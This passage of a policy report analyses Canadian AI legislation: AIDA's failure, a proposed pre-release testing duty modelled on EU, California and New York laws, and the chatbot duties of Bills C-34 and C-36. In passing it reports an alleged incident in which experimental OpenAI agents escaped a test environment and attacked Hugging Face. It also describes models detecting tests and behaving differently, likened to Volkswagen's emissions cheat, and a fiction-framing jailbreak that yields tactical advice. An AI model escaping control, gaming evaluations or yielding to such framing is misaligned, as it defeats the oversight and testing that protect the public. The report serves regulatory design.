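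A better compromise would put the main duty, a usable first definition and a fixed starting date in the Act, and let regulations adjust the threshold. The 2023 amendments did part of this, but they still let cabinet choose when AIDA would take effect and how long companies would then have to make existing systems comply.

### Design and calendar

AIDA died because of Trudeau's resignation, which had nothing to do with AI, but it would probably have died in 2025 even if he had stayed. When he resigned, the committee had not worked on the bill for more than three months. The committee still had to finish the privacy clauses, work through AIDA and return the bill to the House, and the Senate had not begun considering it. A general election was due by October 2025.

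Much of the delay was avoidable. The government waited until November 2022 to open second reading, then spread six days of debate over almost six months. Champagne also had to rewrite AIDA during the committee's study because the original was so vague. A separate AI bill would have avoided the fight over the privacy tribunal, which affected AIDA only because the government had put both in the same bill, but it would still have faced opponents who wanted to start again.

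The government seems to have learned in part from AIDA's failure. It put the chatbot duties and the revived privacy reforms in separate bills, C-34 and C-36, and proposed a commission to enforce them instead of an official in the minister's department. Neither bill brings back AIDA's broad duties for general-purpose AI. Coteau's deepfakes bill, C-277, repeats one of AIDA's weaknesses by leaving penalties to regulations. Ontario's law on public-sector AI is closer to the amended AIDA, since it provides for risk management and accountability frameworks, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute.

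Solomon did not promise a successor to AIDA when Ste-Marie asked him about one in June. An MP who wanted to act first could start with the testing clause of November 2023, which already exists in English and French. The clause would need a definition of the dangers to test for and a rule for what happens when a system fails.

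## A legal duty to test: its parts and what tests can show

A new Canadian testing duty would have to fill the two gaps in AIDA's clause and specify which models are covered, who runs the tests and who sees the results. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have already made these choices, though not always well, so Canadian drafters have existing texts to copy or avoid.

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to test. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and document the work. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

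California's SB 53 relies mostly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. It must also publish the results of its risk assessments with each new model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In both states developers write their own frameworks, so a company can comply by promising only easy tests and then running them.

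The National Law Review articles *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and *New York RAISE Act* give the thresholds, deadlines and fines for each state.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
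| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | None | US$500 million | US$500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is more | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for each repeat |

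### Which models

All three laws select models mainly by the number of calculations used to train them. A developer can estimate that number in advance, and an official can check it against the hardware the company used. The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and New York's count includes later fine-tuning. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, so officials can find out about a model while it is still in training.

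Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it should cover. It may also cover more companies than lawmakers intended, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts will happen as computing gets cheaper.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it can also spare well-funded companies that have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by a former OpenAI chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Under the American laws, a company like that could train an extremely capable model and have only the lighter duties.

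The law could instead cover models that have dangerous abilities, but then someone has to test a model to learn whether the law requires testing. The EU uses a computing threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model is as capable as those above it, judging by such things as benchmark results and the number of users. Canada could start with the American computing threshold, so that foreign developers would already know whether the law covered them, and let regulations add other models later.

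A testing duty can apply at the point of sale, and Canada is not too late to impose one there, because companies bring new models to Canadian customers every few months. But some of the government's advisers doubt that Canada should try. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Benjamin Bergen, then head of the Council of Canadian Innovators, considered it too late for Ottawa's rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to address future uses.

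### Which dangers

California's Act is about "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than US$1 billion in damage. The model would have to do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York uses the same definition. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people besides the shooter, would probably not have met it.

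The EU Act defines systemic risk more loosely, but an official code of practice names four dangers that developers should always assess. These are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

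California deals with ordinary users in a separate statute. Before offering a new companion chatbot that children may use, an operator must assess the risks to them and document how it will reduce those risks, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The statute also requires independent child-safety audits, which Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes as a first in the United States.

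Canada's Senate social affairs committee called for testing before release without saying what to test for. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, another member of the government's task force, proposed an official list of risks that people can see and measure and that cause material harm. Her approach would produce clear tests for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. It would work less well for loss of control, because the worst version has never happened and testers can only look for early signs. A Canadian list should probably include both self-harm and loss of control, as well as chatbots helping users plan attacks on people, which the American catastrophe laws mostly leave out.

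### Who tests

A developer knows its own model best but has commercial reasons to find nothing wrong. New York leaves the testing to the developer, which must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a developer could lawfully report that none did. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had included outside audits in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 does not include them. Wiener told a conference in February that they might return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

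Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they are complying with the state's law, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. This objection has some merit, because a framework can promise "adequate" mitigation and the auditor then has to decide what is adequate. Like AIDA's outside assessor, the auditor would not have to test the model itself.

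Governments can also do some of the testing. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also demand access to the source code, a power that trade rules would make harder for Canada to copy. New York has set up an evaluation centre at Binghamton University with US$55 million in donations and capital. The centre will test advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

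The US government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a short accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a supervising board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. A presidential order in June had already set up voluntary government review of models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

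At a meeting on 3 December, accord signers Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do, the main American developers will have audit reports that Canada could require them to hand over, at very little extra cost to them. Shelly Bruce, the former head of Canada's electronic spy agency, has already urged Ottawa to make companies with large or widely used models commission independent assessments, as Hemmadi reported.

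### When

Most testing laws focus on the period just before release, when the model is finished but the public can't yet use it. Testing at that point can still prevent harm to customers, but it comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. In July 2026, one such danger spread beyond the company where it arose.

While OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off, AI agents running on them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack, alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI had told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California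 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks.

The attack exposes a problem with testing. To find out what a model can do, testers often have to remove the safeguards that would make it refuse, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI did this deliberately. A law that required more of these tests without requiring secure conditions could increase the danger. California and New York address part of the problem by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Under New York's current guidance, the summaries are due 30 days after each quarter ends.

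Tests also go out of date, so the American laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model. The developer initially decides what counts as substantial, which gives it a reason to make many small changes.

### Who sees the results

Publishing everything would help researchers and customers, but also anyone trying to get around the safeguards. The American laws therefore allow companies to redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York requires a developer to justify its redactions and keep the full text for five years.

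California exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from its public records law, according to CalMatters' bill summary. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish an anonymised yearly overview of the incidents, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Voters will be able to see roughly how many incidents there were but not which company had them.

Incident reporting like California's would not have solved the problem Ottawa noticed after Tumbler Ridge. California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, to include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, theft of a model that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The definition does not cover a user who describes violent plans to a chatbot, so OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report to the state when it banned Jesse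 Van Rootselaar's account. A duty to warn police about such users would need a separate clause.

### What follows a bad result

Neither California's nor New York's law expressly prohibits a company from releasing a model that did badly in its tests. The company must publish its assessment and follow its own framework, and it can release the model if that framework allows. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that version and replaced it with the present text.

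In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. For a company with US$10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be US$300 million in the EU and US$1 million per violation, or 0.01 per cent of that revenue, in California. New York adds US$1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to file its disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). At that rate, the charge would take almost three years to reach US$1 million.

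Authorities have had little time to enforce any of this. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago, and New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the state's law takes effect. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but his two claims rely on older, more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He is seeking US$2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus court orders and the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

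OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated testing environments and better controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It replied to the suit that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. To prevent such disputes after an attack, a testing law should specify which records a company has to keep and hand over to investigators.

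### Testing orders in Canadian law

Canadian law already includes a power to order tests. Section 12 of the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act lets the health minister order anyone who makes or imports a consumer product to test or study it and hand over the results. Because the manufacturer or importer does the work, the government does not need its own laboratory for every product. If the company ignores the order, the minister can stop it from selling the product.

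The minister can order a test without first showing that the product is dangerous, but the test must help to verify or secure compliance with the Act. Section 12 is useful because another section prohibits the sale of products that are a danger to human health or safety, and without that prohibition there would be no compliance to verify. An AI law would similarly need a standard to test against, even a fairly general one. Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods like cribs and toys in mind, and the minister probably could not already use it to order tests of a chatbot.

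The law on new chemicals is closer to what an AI law would need, because the duty applies before the sale. Under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999, a company must send the government information about a chemical that is new to Canada before making or importing it. For most new chemicals, the required data increase as the yearly quantity passes 100, 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms. Quantity, like computing power, is an imperfect sign of danger, but a company can measure it and knows in advance which tests it must pay for.

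Officials then have a fixed period to assess the information. If they do nothing, the company may go ahead when the period ends, so a slow department cannot block a product just by delaying. If officials suspect that the chemical is toxic, ministers can impose conditions, prohibit it or demand more data. An AI law could copy this arrangement almost unchanged.

Chemical regulators largely agree on how to run tests, which is a big advantage. Under an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreement, Canada accepts test results from other member countries if a qualified laboratory produced them using the standard methods. AI evaluators don't yet have comparable standards. Once they do, Canada could accept a test from London or San Francisco and spare developers from repeating it.

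### What a clean result proves

A model that refuses all 300 test requests for help with a dangerous task may still have safeguards that fail about 1 per cent of the time. With a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300). By the usual statistical convention, testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower ones.

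After *n* independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate the result cannot rule out | Failures that rate allows in a million similar requests |
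|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. They also apply only to requests like those in the test, which would be a small share of what people ask a chatbot. But some failures are so serious that even one in a million might be too many. A company could perhaps automate three million short conversations, but not a trial in which volunteers spend days in a laboratory to see whether the model makes them better at handling viruses.

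The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers repeat ten different questions 30 times each, they have 300 runs but may have learned about only ten situations. In the extreme case, where the model always answers a given question the same way, ten questions with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of about 26 per cent on new ones.

Attackers also differ from random users. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, most testers who try 300 times will never see a failure. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others which wording worked. Skilled testers therefore spend much of their time hunting for weak points. They are more likely to find a failure this way, but their results don't fairly estimate how often ordinary users will meet one.

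None of these numbers hold if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as Yoshua Bengio told senators the most advanced models seem to do. A model might refuse every dangerous request that looks like a test but answer one in 20 of those that look real, and running the same test another 100,000 times would not reveal this.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and in 2020 an Ontario court fined the company $196.5 million. An AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without an engineer programming it. As with the cars, evaluators can check how a model behaves outside the test, after its release. They can also make tests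 look like real work and examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it has detected the test.

### The objection in the ethics committee

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, told MPs on the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. He wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful systems immediately, preferably by halting production of the computer chips these systems need.

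Krueger's point about tests is correct, and the arithmetic above supports it even for models much weaker than the ones he fears. Whether it counts against a testing duty depends on what the duty requires. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT who testified at the same meeting, wanted companies to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug makers must. He also told MPs that nobody can currently guarantee that an AI product won't help terrorists build a biological weapon. If Parliament required such a guarantee, it would in effect ban the most capable models until the science made one possible. Some people want such a ban, and they should argue for it openly.

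A more modest law would require developers to look for specified dangers and act on what they find. One clear failure proves that a safeguard can fail, and the company can often fix it before anyone gets hurt. If OpenAI's testers had found the fiction loophole that *Mother Jones* described, that would have been useful even though it would have proved nothing about viruses or loss of control. Canada likewise inspects restaurants, even though passing an inspection does not guarantee that nobody will get ill later.

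Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the committee another reason to start early. He said good methods and qualified evaluators develop slowly while nobody has to use them, because they have no customers. Krueger complained that no law required independent oversight. He wanted outside experts to test companies' finished models and see how they had been trained and deployed.

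A testing duty could still create false reassurance. A developer could run 300 easy tests and advertise its model as "tested under Canadian law", and a minister could use the same phrase to avoid doing anything more. Parliament can limit this by requiring companies to publish the number of runs and the failure rate they cannot rule out, and by prohibiting them from presenting a clean result as proof of safety. A company that found no failures in 300 attempts, for example, would have to disclose that the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

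### A bill in five clauses

A Canadian testing bill could be short. The following version is hypothetical and borrows from the laws above:

1. **Coverage.** The Act applies to any company that offers people in Canada a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, if the company and its affiliates had more than US$500 million in revenue the previous year. Regulations may add equally capable models.
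2. **Tests.** Before first offering the model, and after any change that could increase its risks, the company must test it under secure conditions, with and without safeguards. The tests must cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and planned violence, and attempts by the model to escape human control.
3. **Outside evaluator.** An evaluator with no financial interest in the model's success must repeat a sample of the tests and add its own.
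4. **Reports.** The company must send the full results to the industry minister 30 days before release and publish a summary with the number of runs, the failures and the failure rate that the tests cannot rule out. It must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, including incidents during development.
5. **Consequences.** If the tests reveal a serious danger, the company may not offer the model in Canada until it has reduced the danger and tested again. The minister may order further tests. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global revenue, and the Act takes effect one year after royal assent.

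Suppose a Californian company with US$4 billion in revenue wants to launch a model called Juniper on 1 June 2028. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so clause 1 applies. The company has already assessed Juniper for California and New York and can reuse most of that work. It adds tests on planned violence, which neither state requires. Juniper refuses in all 300 attempts to get advice on a shooting.

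The outside evaluator then asks for the same advice in the form of scenes for a novel. Juniper gives usable tactical advice in six of 200 attempts, or 3 per cent. Clause 5 prevents the company from launching Juniper in Canada. The company retrains the model, and the evaluator runs 1,000 new attempts of the same kind without a failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, so if Canadians made 10,000 such requests a year, up to 30 might succeed. The company publishes that figure, sends the new results to the minister and launches Juniper in mid-July, six weeks late.

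Canadians get the model later, and the company pays for an evaluator and some retraining. It would probably use the repaired model everywhere, because keeping a less safe version for other countries would be awkward to explain in court. It could also decide not to sell Juniper in Canada. Tegmark told MPs that American companies would threaten to leave, as OpenAI once did in Europe, and would then stay. His example is encouraging, but the EU is a far larger market than Canada. If the company ignored the Act, it would risk a fine of up to US$120 million.

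Most of this bill could probably pass without a royal recommendation. The riskiest part is the minister's power to order more tests, which the Speaker might treat as a new function. A cautious sponsor could leave that power out.

Some dangers would remain even with all five clauses. If Juniper recognised the evaluator's questions as a test, its refusals would reveal little about how it behaves outside tests. If it escaped during training in California, the federal government might learn of it within 72 hours but could not have prevented it. The company and its evaluator would also decide, at least at first, whether a danger was "serious". The minister would have 30 days to read a long technical report and disagree, perhaps without anyone in the department who had ever tested a frontier model.

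## Bills C-34 and C-36: duties for chatbot companies and a new regulator

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would give chatbot companies their first specific safety duties in Canadian law and create a commission that could fine them for neglecting those duties. Bill C-36 would replace PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for business, and have the same commission enforce the new law. Neither bill would require a company to test a model before release or tell the police about a dangerous user. C-34 would address much of what went wrong before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it would do almost nothing about the risk of losing control of AI systems.

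Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced C-34 on 10 June 2026, and MPs debated it over three days in October. The Commons heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that only one day of testimony was left by 5 December and that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The bill's text has therefore not changed since Miller introduced it. He told the committee he is "open to amendments", but the Liberals have the votes to defeat any he dislikes.

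C-36 has moved more slowly. Evan Solomon introduced it on 15 June, and the Parliament of Canada's bill register (2026) still showed no debate at second reading in late August.

### Which chatbots C-34 covers

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- it communicates over the internet
- people in Canada can reach it through a public website or application
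- it answers in conversation, in an adaptive and human-like way
- a user could, over several exchanges, have something like a lasting friendship, romance or course of therapy with it
- its developer or operator has not fully scripted its answers

The condition about relationships depends on what a system can do, whatever the company sells it for, so it doesn't limit the bill to companion apps. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would probably all meet it, because people already confide in them, but a chatbot that can only give a bank's opening hours would not.

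The duties apply only to "regulated" chatbot services, meaning those with at least a minimum number of users, which Cabinet will set later. Cabinet can also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada, and it can exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose.

The duties fall on the operator, the company that runs the chatbot. A developer that supplies its model to other businesses, or lets anyone download it, would not be responsible for the chatbots others build with it. The blogger arcanistzed points out in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the bill also does not clearly cover AI that people talk to through a device. A talking toy with no website or application might not be covered at all, and cabinet could not add it by regulation because the definition is in the Act.

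### What operators would have to do

C-34 would give chatbot operators a "duty to act responsibly", made up of several narrower duties. The most important of these cover what a chatbot tells users. Operators would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate any of seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence, promotes terrorism or induces a child to self-harm.

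Operators must also reduce the risk of four kinds of harmful behaviour:

- deceiving users about being an AI
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that users might rely on
- manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people or from reality
- encouraging self-harm, suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone

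The commission could add other behaviours by regulation, and this power may be the most useful part of the bill for advanced AI.

The bill also requires a crisis protocol. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and where the user can reach a human being. The bill does not require the chatbot to end the conversation permanently, nor does it require an employee to review it.

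Software that scans private conversations for signs of crisis poses less of a privacy risk than a company that passes those conversations on to someone else, though some people will still dislike the scanning. A chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it, and the bill does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content.

The bill sets a minimum age of 16 for accounts on certain social media services, but children could still use chatbots. Miller explained that chatbots can harm children but are also useful in education (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*). Operators would have to build in the child-protection features the commission prescribes, and check users' ages if they suspect their service provides access to pornography.

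The bill does not explain what makes a chatbot operator's measures "adequate". For social media, the commission must consider how well the measures work, how large the service is and what the operator can afford. Social media companies also do not have to adopt measures that unreasonably limit users' expression. The chatbot sections contain neither provision. Arcanistzed wants clearer criteria so that operators know when their measures are adequate.

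Free-speech advocates have reason to want them too. Writing for the Canadian Constitution Foundation, Dehaas (2026) argues in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* that the bill would censor what chatbots tell people about sensitive subjects. The objection has some force for content that "foments hatred", a category whose limits MPs are still debating, but much less for a chatbot that encourages a shooting. The commission must consider freedom of expression when it writes regulations and guidelines, but the committee could protect users more firmly by copying the social media provisions into the chatbot sections.

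### The digital safety plan

Each operator would have to send the commission a "digital safety plan" for its chatbot. The plan must contain:

- the operator's own assessment of the risks
- the measures it has taken, how well they work and how it knows
- the staff and other resources it devotes to compliance
- the number of complaints from users and what it did about them
- a summary of any research it has done or paid for on harm from the chatbot
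- its criteria for calling the police, and how often it has done so

The operator must publish the plan, but it can leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. It must leave out the circumstances in which it contacted the police. The commission can order an operator to give accredited researchers access to data behind the plan, which could let them check some of the operator's figures.

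A company can hardly judge how well its safeguards work without testing them. But C-34 does not prescribe tests, set a pass mark or require the company to submit a plan before launch. Blair Attard-Frost's proposed amendment on testing would fit well in this part of the bill.

### Telling the police

Section 17 of C-34 would require the commission to issue guidelines on when operators "should" notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill would not require companies to report threats to the police. The commission would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing the guidelines.

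Ignoring the guidelines would not be a violation, because the commission can only penalise breaches of the Act, regulations, orders and similar obligations. A company would only have to disclose the criteria it used. Canadian Heritage accordingly promised transparency about reporting thresholds, but not reporting itself, in its news release *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). Under C-34, OpenAI would have had to tell the commission that it was waiting for evidence of "credible and imminent planning", which is probably a higher bar than the guidelines would set. But it could still have banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without alerting anyone.

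The commission might also be able to make reporting compulsory under section 52, which lets it prescribe measures for when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Calling the police is arguably such a measure. A company would reply that Parliament cannot have meant this, because reporting is voluntary under section 17. Section 128 would support this argument, since it requires the minister to review the Act within three years and recommend whether reporting should become compulsory.

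MPs could settle the question now with an amendment requiring a report whenever an employee has reviewed a conversation and has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk to someone's life. This duty would have covered Van Rootselaar's account if OpenAI's reviewers had such grounds, and it would not force companies to read more conversations than they already do. Companies might respond by reading fewer, though, so the duty would work best with a minimum standard for human review.

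### Powers and fines

Cabinet would appoint three to five full-time commissioners for terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. They could summon witnesses and compel documents as a superior court does. Their inspectors could demand documents from anyone who has them, and enter premises with the occupant's consent or a warrant. If the commission had reasonable grounds to believe an operator was breaking the Act, it could order the operator to do, or stop doing, whatever was necessary to comply.

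These are strong powers to obtain information, and CAISI has none of them. Unlike the 2023 amendments to AIDA, however, the bill does not expressly let inspectors test a model. Commission staff could prompt a public chatbot as any user can, but would need the company's help to examine it without its safeguards.

An operator that breached a duty could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A court could impose a higher fine, of up to $20 million or 5 per cent of revenue, on an operator that disobeyed an order, obstructed an inspector or lied to the commission. The bill does not allow prison sentences, and an operator has a defence if it can show that it exercised due diligence.

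The commission would also accept submissions from the public, including a company's employees. An employee could ask the commission to keep their identity secret, and an official who revealed it could be fined up to $5,000 for a first offence. If C-34 had been in force, any of the OpenAI employees who debated calling the police about Van Rootselaar could have gone to the commission, although it might not have acted in time.

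### Two cases, clause by clause

C-34 was written for cases like one in which a man tells a popular chatbot that he wants to shoot his former colleagues, and it replies that they deserve it. The table shows how far each part of the bill would reach if a model instead helped someone attack a power grid or escaped its developer's control.

| Part of C-34 | Encouraging a shooting | Helping to attack a power grid | Escaping the developer's control |
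|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a regulated chatbot (ss. 2, 7) | Applies if the chatbot has enough users | Applies only if the help comes through such a chatbot | Does not apply to an unreleased model |
| Harmful content (s. 49) | Applies | Applies if the chatbot encourages a damaging attack or trains a terrorist | Does not address escape |
| Crisis protocol (s. 51) | Applies once the user expresses the intention | Applies if the user expresses an intention that could endanger life | Does not apply |
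| Harmful behaviour (s. 53) | Applies | Applies if the chatbot encourages acts that could kill or injure | Applies only if the commission adds this behaviour |
| Police guidelines (s. 17) | Apply, but are voluntary | Apply if someone may kill or injure others, but are voluntary | Do not apply, because a model is not an "individual" |
| Safety plan (s. 58) | Must cover the risk and the safeguards | Must cover the risk where section 49 or 53 applies | Must summarise relevant research on a released chatbot |

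The shooting case is harder to bring under the bill if the chatbot gives advice without encouragement. Under the bill, content incites violence only if it "actively encourages" or threatens violence. Teaching someone the skills for an attack counts as harmful content only if the attack is terrorism or violent extremism, which requires a political, religious or ideological purpose. A calm answer about tactics to a man with a personal grudge might therefore be lawful.

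The tactical advice that ChatGPT reportedly gave Van Rootselaar might fall into this gap. The commission could argue that the advice counts as encouragement, but it would be safer for MPs to add "or assists" to both definitions. The crisis protocol has a similar weakness, because a user who claims to be writing a novel has not expressed an intention to hurt anyone.

Whether the duties cover a chatbot's help with an attack on the power grid depends largely on the attacker's motive. A chatbot that taught an extremist how to cause a deadly blackout by wrecking transformers would be communicating terrorism content. If the attacker only wanted a ransom, the same instructions would probably not be covered unless the chatbot encouraged the attack. Coverage is also less certain for malware that cuts the power without damaging property, since both definitions require property damage or violence against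 a person. The duties would not apply to a model that a hacker downloaded and ran privately.

An escape during development would fall almost entirely outside the bill. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models inside the company, so the public could not reach them through a website or application. Even for released chatbots, the bill regulates how they treat users, not whether they copy themselves, break into computers or resist being switched off. The commission could add such conduct to the list of harmful behaviours. It would then have authority over escapes by public chatbots, but probably not over training and testing before release, when an escape may be most likely.

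Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's non-profit, AI Governance and Safety Canada, calls C-34 a first step. That seems fair, because the bill would create a regulator with real powers over AI companies, and Parliament could expand its duties later. The risk is that MPs will treat the bill as sufficient. Most of the disputes MediaPolicy.ca describes from the hearings concern the age limit and the definition of hatred, so the chatbot sections may reach a vote with little scrutiny.

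### Bill C-36 and personal data

Bill C-36 is the government's third attempt in six years to reform privacy law for business, as Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* describes the bill's lack of a successor to AIDA as separating AI regulation from privacy law. C-36 would still affect AI companies in three ways.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would require businesses to be open about using automated systems for significant decisions about people, and to explain the resulting predictions, recommendations or decisions to them. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment. That is broader than Quebec's rule, which a company can avoid by giving an employee a genuine part in the decision. These duties would help someone whom software had turned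 down for a job or a loan, but most chatbot conversations involve no decision about the user.

People would also gain a right to have their information deleted in some circumstances. According to Bennett Jones' *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, these include cases where a business has broken the Act, the person has withdrawn consent, or the business no longer needs the information for the product or service. The business could anonymise the information instead, as long as there was no reasonably foreseeable risk that anyone could identify the person from it.

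Removing one person's details from a model already trained on them is much harder than deleting a chat log, and may require retraining. OpenAI masks names and phone numbers in training data, which avoids part of the problem for future models. A regulator enforcing C-36 would have to decide what a company must do for people whose details are already in a model.

Third, the regulator itself could impose fines. According to Gowling WLG, the maximum penalty is the greater of $10 million and 3 per cent of global revenue, rising to $25 million or 5 per cent for certain offences. C-36 also gives individuals a right to sue for damages and does not create the separate tribunal that stalled C-27.

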